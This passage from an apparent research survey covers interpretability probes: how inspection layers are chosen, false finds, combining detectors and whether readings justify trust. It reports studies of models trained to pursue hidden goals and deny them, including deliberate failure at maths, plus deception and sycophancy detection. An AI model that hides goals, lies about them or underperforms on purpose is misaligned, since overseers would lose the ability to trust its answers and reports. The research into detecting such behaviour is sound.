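One could also stop requiring a single explanation. In discussing this option, Méloux and colleagues point out that physicists use both the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which posit different entities but predict the same experimental results. The definition of abstraction already implies some plurality. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that every circuit counts as an interpretation of itself, though not a useful one. An engineer who wants to control a network's output can use any of the 159 alignments for XOR, since every swap they describe has the predicted effect.

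The difficulty comes when two explanations imply different causes for the same output. Suppose a model recommends refusing a loan. One matched algorithm uses the applicant's postcode to reach that result, and another uses only income. Either could predict further refusals, but a court that has to decide whether the postcode caused this refusal can't accept both. It needs an experiment for which the two algorithms predict different results, such as replacing the model's representation of the postcode while leaving the income alone. If the model still recommends refusal, it may have ignored the postcode, or it may have used both routes, either of which was enough. Telling these apart requires also blocking the income route and checking whether the postcode still leads to a refusal.

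## How inspection points are chosen

To replace a model's representation of a postcode, researchers need to know at which layer and token to replace it. A large language model has too many inspection points to test them all, so researchers test some and keep the best, rely on a theory about where to look, or combine the two.

### Sweeps scored by probes

In a sweep over layers, researchers train the same kind of probe at every layer, score each one on examples it didn't see in training, and keep the layer with the highest score. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, swept the 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B for deception, high stakes and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief). They used five-fold cross-validation, dividing the examples into five parts, testing on each part a probe trained on the other four, and averaging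 the scores. They kept the honest and deceptive versions of a statement in the same part, so the test statements were new to the probe.

The inspection point for each concept was the earliest layer with the highest cross-validated AUROC, which was layer 12 for deception, 19 for sycophancy and 20 for high stakes. For deception, layers 12 and 13 both had an AUROC of exactly 1, so the earlier one was chosen. Every layer from 11 to 20 reached at least 0.996, so AUROC barely distinguishes layer 12 from its neighbours.

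A sweep also favours the method used to score the layers. Bajwa and Poesio scored the layers with the mean difference, because it takes almost no computation, and then used the chosen layers for five kinds of probe. They acknowledge that this gives the mean difference a mild advantage.

*TRACE* (Garg, Yu and colleagues, 2026) chooses the layer where a probe best separates harmful from safe responses in one dataset, then uses that layer for a second dataset and for editing activations as well as reading them. Reusing the layer on the second dataset is a sound precaution, since those data had no part in the choice. Editing activations there, however, assumes that a good layer for reading them is also a good layer for changing them.

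### Sweeps scored by interventions

Researchers who want to know where a change has an effect can sweep with patching instead. Take two prompts that differ in one token, "The number of legs on the animal that makes webs is" and the same prompt with "honey". Let d be the lead of "8" over "6" in the model's scores. One patches a single layer and position from the "webs" run into the "honey" run and calculates

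(d_patched − d_honey) / (d_webs − d_honey).

If the lead is 4 for "webs", −3 for "honey" and 0.5 after the patch, the patch has moved the lead by 3.5 of the 7 points between the two, so the effect is 0.5. Repeating this at every layer and position gives a map of effects.

Some values in the map are known in advance. Patching the embedding of "webs" must give 1, because the two runs are then identical from that point on. Patching the last position after the last layer must also give 1, because the model computes its prediction from that vector. The informative part is the range of layers over which the effect moves from the word to the end of the prompt.

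Bajwa and Poesio ran a causal sweep with steering. They added the mean difference for deception to the activations of honest transcripts, one layer at a time, asked the model whether the assistant had been deceptive, and measured the effect with the same kind of fraction. They then chose the five consecutive layers with the largest total effect. For deception these were layers 11 to 15, which include the best layer for reading. For high stakes and sycophancy they were layers 6 to 10, well before the best layers for reading, which were layer 20 for high stakes and layer 19 for sycophancy.

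The choice of layers still depends on what counts as an effect. Steering at these layers changed how the model judged a transcript, but in most tests it hardly changed the behaviour in the model's own replies.

Sadeghi and Becker provide a fuller comparison, because they measured reading and steering at the same ten depths. These are some of their results for Llama 3.1 8B, with the best probe at each layer and steering along the mean difference:

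| Layer | Truthfulness: AUROC | Truthfulness: steering effect | Sentiment: AUROC | Sentiment: steering effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.946 | 0.455 | 0.971 | 0.300 |
| 14 | 0.960 | 0.333 | 0.980 | 0.849 |
| 18 | 0.952 | 0.117 | 0.974 | 1.065 |
| 28 | 0.937 | 0.011 | 0.964 | 1.135 |

The steering effects for the two properties are in different units, so only the trend within each column matters. Truthfulness was almost as easy to read at layer 28 as at layer 10, but steering it at layer 28 had almost no effect. The limit on side effects can't explain this, because for truthfulness it was looser at layer 28 than at the early layers.

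The likely reason is that the residual stream keeps information after the model has finished using it. If layers 12 to 18 use information about whether an answer is true, a probe can still find that information at layer 28, but changing it there is too late to affect those earlier layers. Sentiment behaves differently probably because Sadeghi and Becker measured it by the scores of positive and negative words, which a late change can raise or lower directly.

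### Fixing the layer in advance

Researchers can also choose a layer before looking at any results. Sadeghi and Becker chose the layer at 44% of each model's depth, then ran the sweep to check their choice. For three properties in three models, the AUROC at the chosen layer was at most 0.006 below the best layer's. From three-eighths of the depth onwards, the AUROC for any one property and model varied by no more than 0.04.

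Using a fixed layer made reading almost no worse but weakened steering more. In Llama, steering for truthfulness would have been about a third stronger at layer 10 than at the fixed layer, 14, and steering for sentiment would have improved by a similar amount at layer 16.

Choosing an inspection point from a theory about depth can also miss the best layer. In *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models*, Liang and Wang (2025) place their probes at 95% depth by default because they expect high layers to hold the most abstract meaning. But when they searched for the best layer in Llama 3.1 8B, they found it was layer 22, at about 69% depth.

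### Automatic search

Liang and Wang's search looks for the layer that best reveals invented names, dates and citations. Their probes have hidden layers, so training one takes longer than calculating a mean difference, and they want to try as few layers as possible. They give each layer ℓ a utility,

U(ℓ) = wA(ℓ) − (1 − w)L(ℓ),

where A is the probe's performance and L is the model's loss in predicting text, both rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The weight w sets how much each counts.

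Bayesian optimisation fits a curve through the utilities measured so far, with a margin of uncertainty that widens away from the layers already tried. It then picks the layer with the highest expected improvement,

E[max(0, U(ℓ) − U_best)].

If the best utility so far is 0.70, a layer certain to give 0.71 has an expected improvement of 0.01. A layer equally likely to give 0.60 or 0.80 has an expected improvement of 0.05, so the search tries that layer next. Liang and Wang started with three random layers and used the method to choose five more, so they trained eight probes instead of 32.

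This search saves work only if each trial takes a lot of compute. For linear probes on saved activations, testing every layer takes little compute and removes the need to guess. Liang and Wang also prove that the search approaches the best layer as the number of trials grows without limit, but an ordinary sweep tests every layer in 32 trials, and the proof gives little assurance about a search that stops after eight.

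The loss term L is also questionable. A probe that only reads a frozen model can't change the model's predictions, so L matters only if one adjusts the model along with the probe. The algorithm also calculates L from an assumed formula instead of measuring it.

The search found layer 29 for Qwen2.5 7B. That model has 28 layers, so the number fits only if the count includes the embedding.

### Conditions a layer must meet

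A sweep always finds a best-scoring layer, even if no layer is any good. To avoid relying on a bad layer, Wu and Shi (2026), in *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue*, set conditions that a layer must meet before they use it. They studied how Gemma 4 12B, an open Google model with 48 layers, explains the behaviour of a doctor, Dr Bauer, who learns that a colleague is committing billing fraud. They trained one probe for each of four motives: duty, concern for others, self-interest and intent to harm. The training texts described 70 everyday events, each in versions with different motives. On each probe's scale, texts that state the motive average 1 and texts that state its opposite average 0.

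They tested every third layer from 6 to 45 and admitted a layer for a motive if it passed these checks:

1. The probe has an AUROC of at least 0.8 on events it wasn't trained on.
2. Adding an irrelevant sentence, such as "Dr Bauer did this on a Tuesday afternoon", changes the average reading by less than 0.2.
3. For intent to harm only, a sentence denying the motive gets an average reading below 0.5. This catches probes that respond to the word "harm" whether or not the text denies it.

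Layers 27 to 45 passed for self-interest and intent to harm, layers 33 to 45 for concern for others, and layers 15, 18 and 27 to 45 for duty. Wu and Shi averaged the readings over all the layers that passed, so they didn't have to choose a single best layer. In the version of the model before instruction training, no layer passed for concern for others or self-interest. A sweep would still have produced a best layer there, and someone might have interpreted its readings.

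The admitted layers were chosen in a pilot study, registered publicly and checked again on new data, where every layer passed. The second check was fairly easy because the new data changed only the age, gender and student status of the simulated people answering the questions, which had little effect on the results. A new story would have been a harder test. The conditions test only whether a reading is valid, not whether the model uses what the probe reads.

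Wu and Shi chose layer 33 for steering all four motives, the first layer admitted for all of them. An earlier test had shown that the direction of the probe for intent to harm was useless for steering. Small shifts along it barely changed the model's ratings, while large ones left the model unable to answer with a number. They steered along differences between average activations instead.

### Which token to read

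The last position is a common choice because it has access to the whole text, but whether it is the best depends on where the evidence lies. Bajwa and Poesio compared reading the last token with averaging over all the tokens they allowed the probe to see. For mean-difference probes on held-out examples of the same kind as the training data, the AUROC was:

| Property | Last token | Average over tokens |
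|---|---|---|
| Deception | 0.948 | 1.000 |
| High stakes | 0.885 | 0.962 |
| Sycophancy | 0.976 | 0.928 |

The sycophantic and honest replies follow a template and usually differ only in the last word, so averaging over tokens dilutes the difference. Whether a situation is high-stakes depends on the whole description. A probe that learned how much weight to give each token did well on all three (1.000, 0.996 and 0.974), though it also used a different method to find its direction.

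In Sadeghi and Becker's comparison, scoring the last token usually worked best. Scoring every token and keeping the highest score lowered the AUROC by 0.04 to 0.10. However, they had fitted the direction at the last token, so the drop shows that such a direction transfers poorly to other positions. A direction fitted on all tokens might have done better.

Researchers also have to decide which tokens to exclude. In Bajwa and Poesio's deception data, the instructions describe the model as "honest" or "deceptive". A probe given those words could distinguish the examples by the words alone, which would show nothing about deception, so they gave it only the answer. In their high-stakes data, more than half of the tokens were formatting that was the same in every example, and including them weakened the signal.

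Layer and position are best chosen together. The spelling signal that Acharya and colleagues found at the end of a question has one part in the early layers and another in the late layers, and only the late part grows with model size. Taking the best layer at that position may select the early part in a small model and the late part in a large one, so a comparison of the two models would mix different signals. The researchers therefore also report the first quarter and the second half of the layers separately.

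### A test of introspection that depends on the layer

In November 2026, a study of whether models can report on their own processing showed how much the choice of layer can affect a conclusion. Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, used OLMo 3 32B, a model with 64 layers whose developers publish its weights from many stages of training. Their prompt lists nine short sentences, such as "The dog barks loudly", warns that one or more may be altered inside the model while the words stay the same, and asks which sentence was altered. As the model reads one of the sentences, the researchers add the same vector at each of its words:

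h′ = h + αrv,

where v is a direction of length 1, r is the typical length of an activation at that layer, and α is the strength. Half of the texts used directions for concepts such as volcanoes or origami, and the other half used random directions.

The model's answer is whichever digit from 1 to 9 has the highest score as the next token, so guessing is right 11.1% of the time. For comparison, a linear probe at layer 24 reads the activation at the same final position and predicts which sentence the researchers altered. With α = 4, the results were:

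| Stage of training | Layer where the vector was added | Probe | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished base model | 6 | 83.1% | 37.7% |
| Finished base model | 0 | 99.1% | 89.6% |
| After 8.4 billion tokens | 0 | 98.3% | 11.1% |

A probe trained on shuffled labels scored only 12.0% in the first setting, so the information was really there. The 45-point gap between the probe and the model in that setting isn't a general limit on what the model can report, because moving the change to layer 0 cuts the gap to less than 10 points. Testing only the first setting would probably have led someone to conclude that the model detects changes to its own activations but can seldom report them. The last two rows show that training matters too, since at the same setting the early version of the model could only guess.

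The comparison somewhat favors the probe, which learned from 288 labelled trials, while the model saw no examples. Rubin and colleagues also tried five layers and five strengths, and they disclose that they chose the main setting, layer 0 and α = 4, after seeing the results. As a check, they selected the setting with the best answers on two of their three samples of sentences and scored it on the third. They arrived at the same setting in all three rounds, so the high score is unlikely to be luck, though the rounds share data and aren't independent.

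Even 89.6% is weak evidence of introspection in any broad sense. The vector was four times as long as a typical activation, and the researchers added it after the first layer, which may be much like giving the model strange input. Networks with random weights also carried a trace of the change. In a version of the test without a question and with α = 8, a probe on such networks found the altered sentence 31.5% of the time just after the list and 21.5% after another 256 tokens, compared with about 11% without the vector. When Rubin and colleagues blocked attention from the altered sentence to later tokens, the trace disappeared. Attention alone seems to spread the information, so a model could learn to report it without being able to inspect its processing in general.

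### False finds in a large search

Suppose researchers look for a property at 80 layers and 10 token positions in a model that doesn't represent it anywhere. They count a site as a find if its score would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. On average, 800 × 0.01 = 8 sites will pass. If the sites were independent, the chance of at least one false find would be

1 − 0.99⁸⁰⁰ ≈ 99.97%.

Neighbouring layers aren't independent, because the residual stream carries most of its contents from one to the next. The average number of false finds is still eight, but they tend to cluster, and a run of adjacent layers looks more convincing than eight scattered sites.

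The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests, giving 0.01/800 = 0.0000125. This keeps the chance of any false positive at or below 1%, but it can miss weak signals. A permutation test accounts for the clustering. Researchers shuffle the labels, repeat the whole sweep and record the best score, perhaps 1,000 times. The best score with the real labels must beat 99% of the best scores with shuffled labels.

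、Picking the best result from many also inflates its score. With 50 positive and 50 negative test examples, the best of 800 independent but useless detectors would reach an AUROC of about 0.68 on average. With 1,000 examples of each, it would reach only about 0.54. Scores are also inflated when the detectors find a real signal, because the winning layer is usually one that the test examples happened to suit.

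Acharya and colleagues measured how much accuracy is overstated when the same data are used to choose a layer and to score it. They tested 12 layers per model and chose the layer for each part of the data using the other parts. Reporting the highest score over all layers instead would have raised the reported accuracy by 0.001 to 0.019, depending on the task. The true overstatement may be somewhat larger, because the probes that helped choose a layer had partly trained on the examples later used to test it. A search over hundreds of sites with fewer examples could easily overstate accuracy by more.

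### What to disclose

A reader can judge a chosen inspection point only by knowing how the researchers searched for it. A report on inspection should state:

- all the layers, token positions and components tried, and how many strengths or kinds of probe at each;
- how it counts layers, because "layer 0" is the embedding for Acharya and colleagues but the output of the first layer for Rubin and colleagues;
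- which tokens the probe could read and how it combined them;
- the score and data that decided the choice, and whether the same data produced the main result;
- whether the researchers fixed the point before or after seeing results;
- the scores at the other layers, with a control such as shuffled labels;
- for interventions, the layer and strength used and the side effects on unrelated text.

A report should also include controls that fail. When Rubin and colleagues ran the test without a question on the trained model, the probe scored 14.3% with no vector added, more than chance could easily explain. They couldn't find the cause, so they published the figure and didn't use that comparison to say how training changes the spread of the signal.

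## What agreement between inspection points adds

Even at a well-chosen inspection point, a good detector can be wrong most of the times it flags an output. Suppose 1 output in 1,000 is deceptive, and a probe flags 95% of the deceptive outputs but also 1% of the honest ones. Among 100,000 outputs, it flags 95 of the 100 deceptive ones and 999 of the 99,900 honest ones, so 95 of its 1,094 flags, about 9%, are correct.

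With an equally good detector at another inspection point, we could act only when both fire. If their errors are independent, both fire on about 90 of the deceptive outputs (0.95 × 0.95 × 100) and on about 10 of the honest ones (0.01 × 0.01 × 99,900), so about 90% of the joint alarms are right. If they make exactly the same errors, 9% are right, the same as with one detector.

### Independent errors

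Real pairs of detectors fall in between. The important number is q, the chance that the second detector also fires on an honest output that the first wrongly flagged.

| q | Honest outputs that both flag | Share of joint alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (independent errors) | 10 | 90% |
| 10% | 100 | 47% |
| 50% | 500 | 15% |
| 100% (identical errors) | 999 | 9% |

Even when the second detector repeats only 10% of the first one's false alarms (q = 10%), more than half of the joint alarms are wrong.

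Independence here refers only to the detectors' errors. The readings of two good detectors should often agree, because both respond to deception. To estimate q, one has to run both detectors on outputs known to be honest and count how often they raise false alarms together. This takes a lot of data, because 1,000 honest outputs would yield only about ten false alarms from the first detector.

### Why neighbouring layers make the same errors

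The residual stream carries most of its contents forward, so a probe at layer 41 will probably make the same mistakes as a probe at layer 40. For example, both might flag an honest summary of a novel about a swindler as deceptive.

Suppose two probes use the same direction at layers 40 and 41. Among honest outputs, the score at layer 40 has a variance of 1, and layer 41 adds independent variation with a variance of 0.1. The correlation between the two scores is then 1/√1.1, or about 0.95. After ten such layers, the correlation with the layer 40 score is still 1/√2, or about 0.71.

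Averaging doesn't help much at these correlations. For n scores with a variance of 1 and a correlation of ρ between every pair, the variance of the average is

ρ + (1 − ρ)/n.

Five independent scores would reduce the variance to 0.2. Five scores with a correlation of 0.95 reduce it only to 0.96.

Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, probed Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters in the middle of a chain of reasoning to predict whether the final answer would be correct. Layer 23 was the best single layer in both models, so they also tested probes on 2, 3, 5 and 8 adjacent layers centred on it.

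| Layers read | AUROC, 4B model | AUROC, 8B model |
|---|---|---|
| 23 | 0.726 | 0.712 |
| 23 and 24 | 0.725 | 0.715 |

Adding a third layer changed the score by less than the width of its 95% confidence interval. Those intervals are nearly 0.04 wide, so a small benefit is possible, but the sweep gives no reason to count eight neighbouring layers as eight independent pieces of evidence.

### Probes that combine layers

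A larger comparison did find a small benefit. Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, trained linear probes to distinguish factual from hallucinated answers, using three models and three datasets. Their method, LayerMix, scores every layer by cross-validation on the training data, keeps the best five and averages their probes' predictions. The five are usually neighbouring layers.

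| Detector | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|
| Average of the best five layers | 0.954 |
| Best single layer, chosen with hindsight | 0.952 |
| Average of all layers | 0.944 |
| Middle layer only | 0.941 |
| CLAP, a joint probe on all layers | 0.928 |

LayerMix beat the best single layer in all nine combinations of model and dataset, by 0.0004 to 0.0086, so the errors of neighbouring layers are not quite identical. Its more practical advantage is that nobody has to know the best layer in advance.

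In *Cross-Layer Attention Probing for Fine-Grained Hallucination Detection*, Suresh, Aljundi and colleagues (2025) introduced CLAP, a small transformer that learns how much weight to give each layer. They tested it on five older models. When trained and tested on each model's most likely answers, CLAP had an AUROC 0.001 to 0.025 higher than a linear probe on the last layer. The last layer is often not the best one, so part of this gain may come from reading better layers rather than from combining them. The researchers also report larger gains on subjects outside the training data, where a choice of layer is most likely to go wrong.

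The largest reported gap between single-layer and multi-layer probes has several possible causes. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) studied versions of Qwen3.6 27B that other researchers had trained to pursue a hidden goal and deny it. Linear probes on single layers in the deeper part of the model reached median AUROCs of 0.74 to 0.86 on these denials. A joint probe on six layers, spread from 30% to 90% of depth, reached 0.94. But the joint probe also used every token of the last exchange, while each linear probe used only one, and it had 7.6 million parameters, compared with about 5,000 for a linear probe. In another test, Hollinsworth and colleagues removed the model's written reasoning, added the question "Did you respond truthfully?" and gave every probe that input. A plain average of six linear probes then reached a median of 0.90, and the joint probe reached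 0.91.

Finding a signal at many depths is only weak evidence that it has many sources. *Pre-Generation Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models via Soft-Target Attention Probing* (2026) reports that information about upcoming hallucinations is spread through the network, and that middle layers are among the best places to detect it. A single early computation would produce the same pattern if its result stayed in the residual stream.

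### Agreement between methods

Different methods tend to fail for different reasons, so agreement between them can be worth more than agreement between layers.

| Method | What it tests | A typical way to go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | Whether activations separate labelled examples | It learns a cue that merely accompanies the label |
| Lens | Which words an activation favours | It misses concepts that have no token of their own |
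| Intervention | Whether changing an activation changes the output | It creates an activation that no real text would produce |
| Behaviour | What the model does in a chosen situation | The model acts differently in other situations |

In the spider example, a probe might fire because its training texts about spiders all mentioned webs. That flaw would not make the model answer "6" after someone swaps "spider" for "ant". The swap is a useful second test because it could fail even when the probe fires. Steering along the probe's own direction would be a less independent test, since a flaw in the direction would affect both results.

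Methods that look different can still make the same errors. Hollinsworth and colleagues compared their joint probe with two other readings of the same denials. One was an activation oracle, a copy of the model retrained to answer questions about activations. The other was self-report, measured by how strongly the model favoured admitting the lie over denying it when asked whether it had been truthful. They set each method's alarm threshold to flag at most 2% of honest answers.

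| Hidden goal or behaviour | Lies caught by the oracle | By self-report | By the probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promoting a cloud provider | 99% | 89% | 94% |
| Gender (female version) | 92% | 74% | 48% |
| Gender (male version) | 88% | 61% | 25% |
| Self-promotion | 44% | 43% | 17% |
| Animal welfare | 42% | 35% | 50% |
| Invented citations | 31% | 28% | 37% |
| Optimism in some contexts | 13% | 7% | 42% |
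| Deliberate failure at maths | 6% | 6% | 5% |

The oracle and self-report rank the eight models in the same order, while the probe's ranking is quite different. This may be because the oracle and self-report both use the language model itself to judge the answer. If so, it would be better to combine either of them with the probe than with each other, even though the probe catches fewer lies in several rows of the table. The table doesn't show whether two methods caught the same individual lies or raised the same false alarms, so it can't confirm this.

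### Robustness analysis and shared assumptions

Philosophers of science call a result robust if several independent methods lead to it. Wimsatt's *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination* (1981) describes four steps in robustness analysis: applying a variety of independent methods, looking for what stays the same in their results, determining the conditions under which it stays the same, and explaining the cases in which it doesn't.

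Wimsatt supports the approach with a calculation. If each step of an argument has a chance p of being wrong, a chain of m independent steps is sound with probability (1 − p)ᵐ. But if m independent arguments each support the conclusion, and each has a chance p of failing, the chance that all of them fail is pᵐ. At p = 0.1, a chain of three steps fails about 27% of the time, while three separate arguments all fail 0.1% of the time. Likewise, the chance that the two detectors with independent errors both fail is the product of their individual chances of failing.

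The calculation requires independence, and Wimsatt gives a case in which scientists wrongly assumed it. Scientists had used twelve mathematical models to study group selection, the idea that natural selection acts on whole groups as well as on individuals. Almost all of the models implied that group selection would rarely matter. Then the biologist Michael Wade found strong group selection in experiments with flour beetles. He reexamined the models and found five unrealistic assumptions, each of which made group selection look weaker. One was that groups differ in how long they last but not in how fast they reproduce. Every model included at least three of these assumptions, and five included all of them. Wimsatt calls this kind of agreement illusory robustness.

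The philosopher Ian Hacking's example of independent methods is microscopes that use unrelated physical processes, so that an artefact of one is unlikely to appear in another. Stegenga and Menon call this ontic independence, meaning that the methods differ in their material or theoretical basis. Probes, lenses and steering are less independent of one another than Hacking's microscopes, because they usually all rely on the assumption that a concept is a direction in activation space.

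Statistical independence is also hard to secure. Harris (2021), in *The epistemic value of independent lies*, argues that one well-known defence of robustness analysis relies on a kind of probabilistic independence that scientific models can't have. Schupbach, in *Robustness, Diversity of Evidence, and Probabilistic Independence*, proposes replacing that requirement with an eliminative approach, in which a new method adds support if it can rule out a rival explanation that the earlier results left open.

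This seems the more useful standard for language models, because researchers can use it to choose their next test. Suppose a probe, a lens and a steering vector all come from the same 500 pairs of honest and deceptive answers, and the deceptive answers all involve role-play. The three methods may then agree on every output because they all detect role-play. A fourth method built from the same pairs would add little evidence. Running the existing three on honest role-play, such as dialogue for a stage villain, would directly test whether they detect role-play rather than deception.

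### When the readings disagree

Sometimes a fact is readable in the middle layers but missing from the answer. This is often harmless. For example, the answer "8" leaves out "spider" because the question didn't ask for the animal. When the question does call for the fact, the model may be concealing it, may have lost it during the computation, or may never have represented it, in which case the reading is wrong.

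Bhatia, Sripada and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Semantics Tracing*, describe what looks like a lost fact. They gave a small Qwen model a prompt in which the word "river" settles the meaning of "bank", and read each layer with the logit lens. River-related words came first, but finance-related words overtook them in later layers, and the model continued with the financial meaning. Nothing in the prompt gave the model a reason to hide the river. The researchers also replaced words in the prompt to see which ones mattered, but that doesn't show that the change between layers caused the error. Restoring the earlier, river-related content in a later layer and getting the right answer would be better evidence.

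A probe can give bad readings even when it works well on its own task. Subhnil and colleagues trained two probes on the same layers, one to predict whether the final answer was correct and the other based partly on how often fresh continuations succeeded. They then compared pairs of failed reasoning attempts, one that a single step had made unrecoverable and one that could still have succeeded. The first probe scored the unrecoverable attempt higher in 76% of pairs, and the second did so in only 40%. Both probes used the same kind of activations, so the reversal comes from how the researchers built the probes.

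Failing to find an answer in the activations is no more conclusive than finding one. Subhnil and colleagues cite work by Nadaf in which two lenses and a probe all failed to find an answer, but steering with vectors from the model still produced the answer. This happened in 5 of 72 combinations of task and model.

The three explanations predict different results in further tests:

| Test | Concealment | Failed computation | Bad reading |
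|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the reason to hide the fact and change nothing else | The model states the fact | The answer usually stays wrong | The model still doesn't state the fact |
| Read the activation with a method built from other data | The fact is there | The fact is there, but may fade in later layers | The fact is usually absent |
| Restore the fact in later layers | The model may still withhold it | The answer improves | No specific improvement |

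Hollinsworth and colleagues used a version of the first test. They kept only multiple-choice questions that a model answered with the same letter in all ten neutral attempts, then added a hint pointing to another letter. If the model switched, they counted the new answer as contrary to its belief. A switch is reasonable evidence that the model knowingly gave a false answer, but a convincing hint could also change the belief itself. It is therefore better to remove a motive to lie, such as a reward, than to remove information.

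The model that deliberately fails at maths is a difficult real case. Its denials contradicted its training, but the probe's AUROC on them was only 0.63. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model may not believe it has the goal when asked about it without context, so the denial wouldn't be a lie. As evidence, they note that the oracle also did worse on this model than on any other, and that the probe's AUROC rose to 0.93 when the conversation already contained an example of the model failing at a maths problem.

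I don't think this rules out a bad reading. The oracle's AUROC was 0.80, so the activations held information that the probe missed, though the oracle also read more of them. The researchers had kept only denials for which the model's written reasoning revealed the goal, and they removed this reasoning before taking the readings. They also showed each of the other seven models an example of its own hidden behaviour, and the AUROC rose for all of them. These examples may have helped because the probe was trained on statements that contradict something earlier in the conversation, and an example turns the denial into such a statement. One could check this by showing the same failed maths problem to the original model, which has no hidden goal, and asking it the same question. If the probe flagged that model's honest denial too, the rise to 0.93 would reflect the conversation more than what the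 model believes.

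## The argument from internal evidence to justified trust

Suppose a pharmacist asks a language model whether a patient can safely take two drugs together. The model answers "yes", and a probe at layer 40 indicates that the model represents this answer as true. Concluding from the probe reading that the pharmacist should rely on the answer requires several assumptions, each of which can fail separately.

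### Trust and warranted trust

*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues, 2021) defines trusting a model as believing it can keep a contract and accepting being vulnerable to what it does. A contract is an explicit expectation, such as "the answers are correct" or "the model doesn't discriminate by race". Trust requires risk, so a pharmacist who already knows the answer isn't trusting the model. A model is trustworthy with respect to a contract if it can keep that contract.

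Trust in a model is warranted if the model's trustworthiness causes it. One can test this by making the model worse and seeing whether people trust it less. A pharmacist who trusts a model because of its polished interface would trust it just as much if its answers got worse, so this trust is unwarranted, even if the model is excellent. In the terms of *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023), such trust can be appropriate without being warranted.

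A probe can make a model's answers look more reliable without giving users good reason to trust them. If a company labels its model's answers "internally verified", and the label would appear just as often on false answers as on true ones, trust based on the label is unwarranted, however sophisticated the probe.

Jacovi and colleagues distinguish two sources of warranted trust. Intrinsic trust comes from seeing that the model's reasoning matches what the user considers sound, as when a patient trusts a doctor who cites respectable studies. Extrinsic trust comes from behaviour, as when a patient trusts a doctor with a long history of correct diagnoses. Internal inspection is meant to support intrinsic trust, but this requires a user who understands the model's reasoning and knows what good reasoning on the subject looks like. A pharmacist may recognise a sound argument about drug metabolism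 but probably can't judge a probe's score, so their trust in the probe has to be extrinsic, based on how well it did in tests.

### Creel's three kinds of transparency

Inspection could also make different things visible. Creel (2020), in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, distinguishes three kinds of transparency. Functional transparency is knowledge of which algorithm a system follows. Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code carries out that algorithm. Run transparency is knowledge of what happened when the program ran on particular data and hardware.

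None of these kinds of transparency guarantees another. Cosmic rays can flip bits in the computers of balloon-borne telescopes, and reading the code would not reveal the error. It is also possible to trace every neuron's response to an image and still not know why the network classified it correctly. The pharmacist's probe provides a little run transparency, since it reads one activation from one run. Run transparency is the relevant kind for trusting a single answer, but predicting the answers to other questions would also take some functional transparency.

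### True answers and sincere answers

"The answer is true" and "the model is sincere" are different contracts, and a model can keep one while breaking the other.

| | The answer is true | The answer is false |
|---|---|---|
| The model represents it as true | Sincere and correct | Sincere error |
| The model represents it as false | Insincere, correct by accident | Insincere and wrong, as in an ordinary lie |

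*The MASK Benchmark* (2025) separates honesty from accuracy for this reason. It attributes a belief to a model only if the model answers related questions consistently, which larger models did more often.

A sincere statement can still mislead. Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, tested three open models and found that some of them reliably deceive with misleading statements that aren't false. For example, "Many patients take both drugs" could be true but misleading if the combination is dangerous for people with kidney disease.

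### The five premises

The argument from the probe's reading to trust in the answer runs as follows:

1. The reading correctly identifies what the activation represents.
2. The answer depends on what the activation represents.
3. The inspected points cover the routes that matter to the answer.
4. Researchers validated the method on similar cases.
5. What the model represents bears on whether the answer is true.

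If all five premises hold, the pharmacist has good reason to believe the answer. The first four are enough to trust that it is sincere. But doubts add up, as in Wimsatt's chain of steps. If each premise has an independent 10% chance of being false, the probability that all five are true is only 59%.

### What the probe has learned (premise 1)

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, tested whether probes really detect that a model represents a statement as true. They used LLaMA 30b, a Meta model from 2023, and a method by Azaria and Mitchell. They trained probes on true and false statements such as "The hyena has a freshwater habitat", and tested them on a subject left out of the training. Then they tested them on negated statements, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". At layer 56 of 60, the accuracy was:

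| Training data | Facts | Negated facts | Companies | Negated companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other subjects, without the added negations | 82.1% | 37.3% | 76.6% | 46.0% |
| All subjects, plus negated statements about the other subject | – | 56.8% | – | 62.9% |

Guessing would give about 50%. A probe that ignored the word "not" would classify a negated statement the same way as the original. It would be right only where it had misclassified the original, about 18% of the time for the facts. The 37.3% suggests that the probes often did something like this.

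More varied training data would help, but Levinstein and Herrmann don't expect it to solve the problem. Researchers can only label statements whose truth is settled, and among these, truth correlates with other properties, such as being commonly believed or easy to verify online. A probe that had learned to detect common belief instead of truth would look nearly perfect in tests, but it would label the claim that a dangerous drug combination is safe as true if most people believed it.

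Training without labels has a similar weakness. Contrast-consistent search, a method by Burns and others, trains a probe p on pairs of a statement x⁺ and its negation x⁻ by minimising

(1 − p(x⁺) − p(x⁻))² + min(p(x⁺), p(x⁻))².

The first term makes the two probabilities add up to 1. The second pushes one of them towards 0, so the probe can't return 0.5 for everything. On LLaMA 30b, the probes met both requirements well, but their accuracy was only 50% to 57%. At layer 56, plain statements scored 0.99 on average and negated ones 0.01, so the probe had learned to detect negation. Even in a better version, consistency alone couldn't identify truth, because P(A) + P(not A) = 1 also holds when A is "x is true and commonly believed".

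In response to these failures, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four conditions for calling a representation a belief. A representation can meet each of them to a greater or lesser degree:

- Accuracy: it is mostly right on questions where the model should know the answer.
- Coherence: it gives consistent verdicts on negations, combinations and rewordings.
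- Uniformity: the same way of reading it works across subjects.
- Use: the model relies on it, as one relies on a belief, to produce its output.

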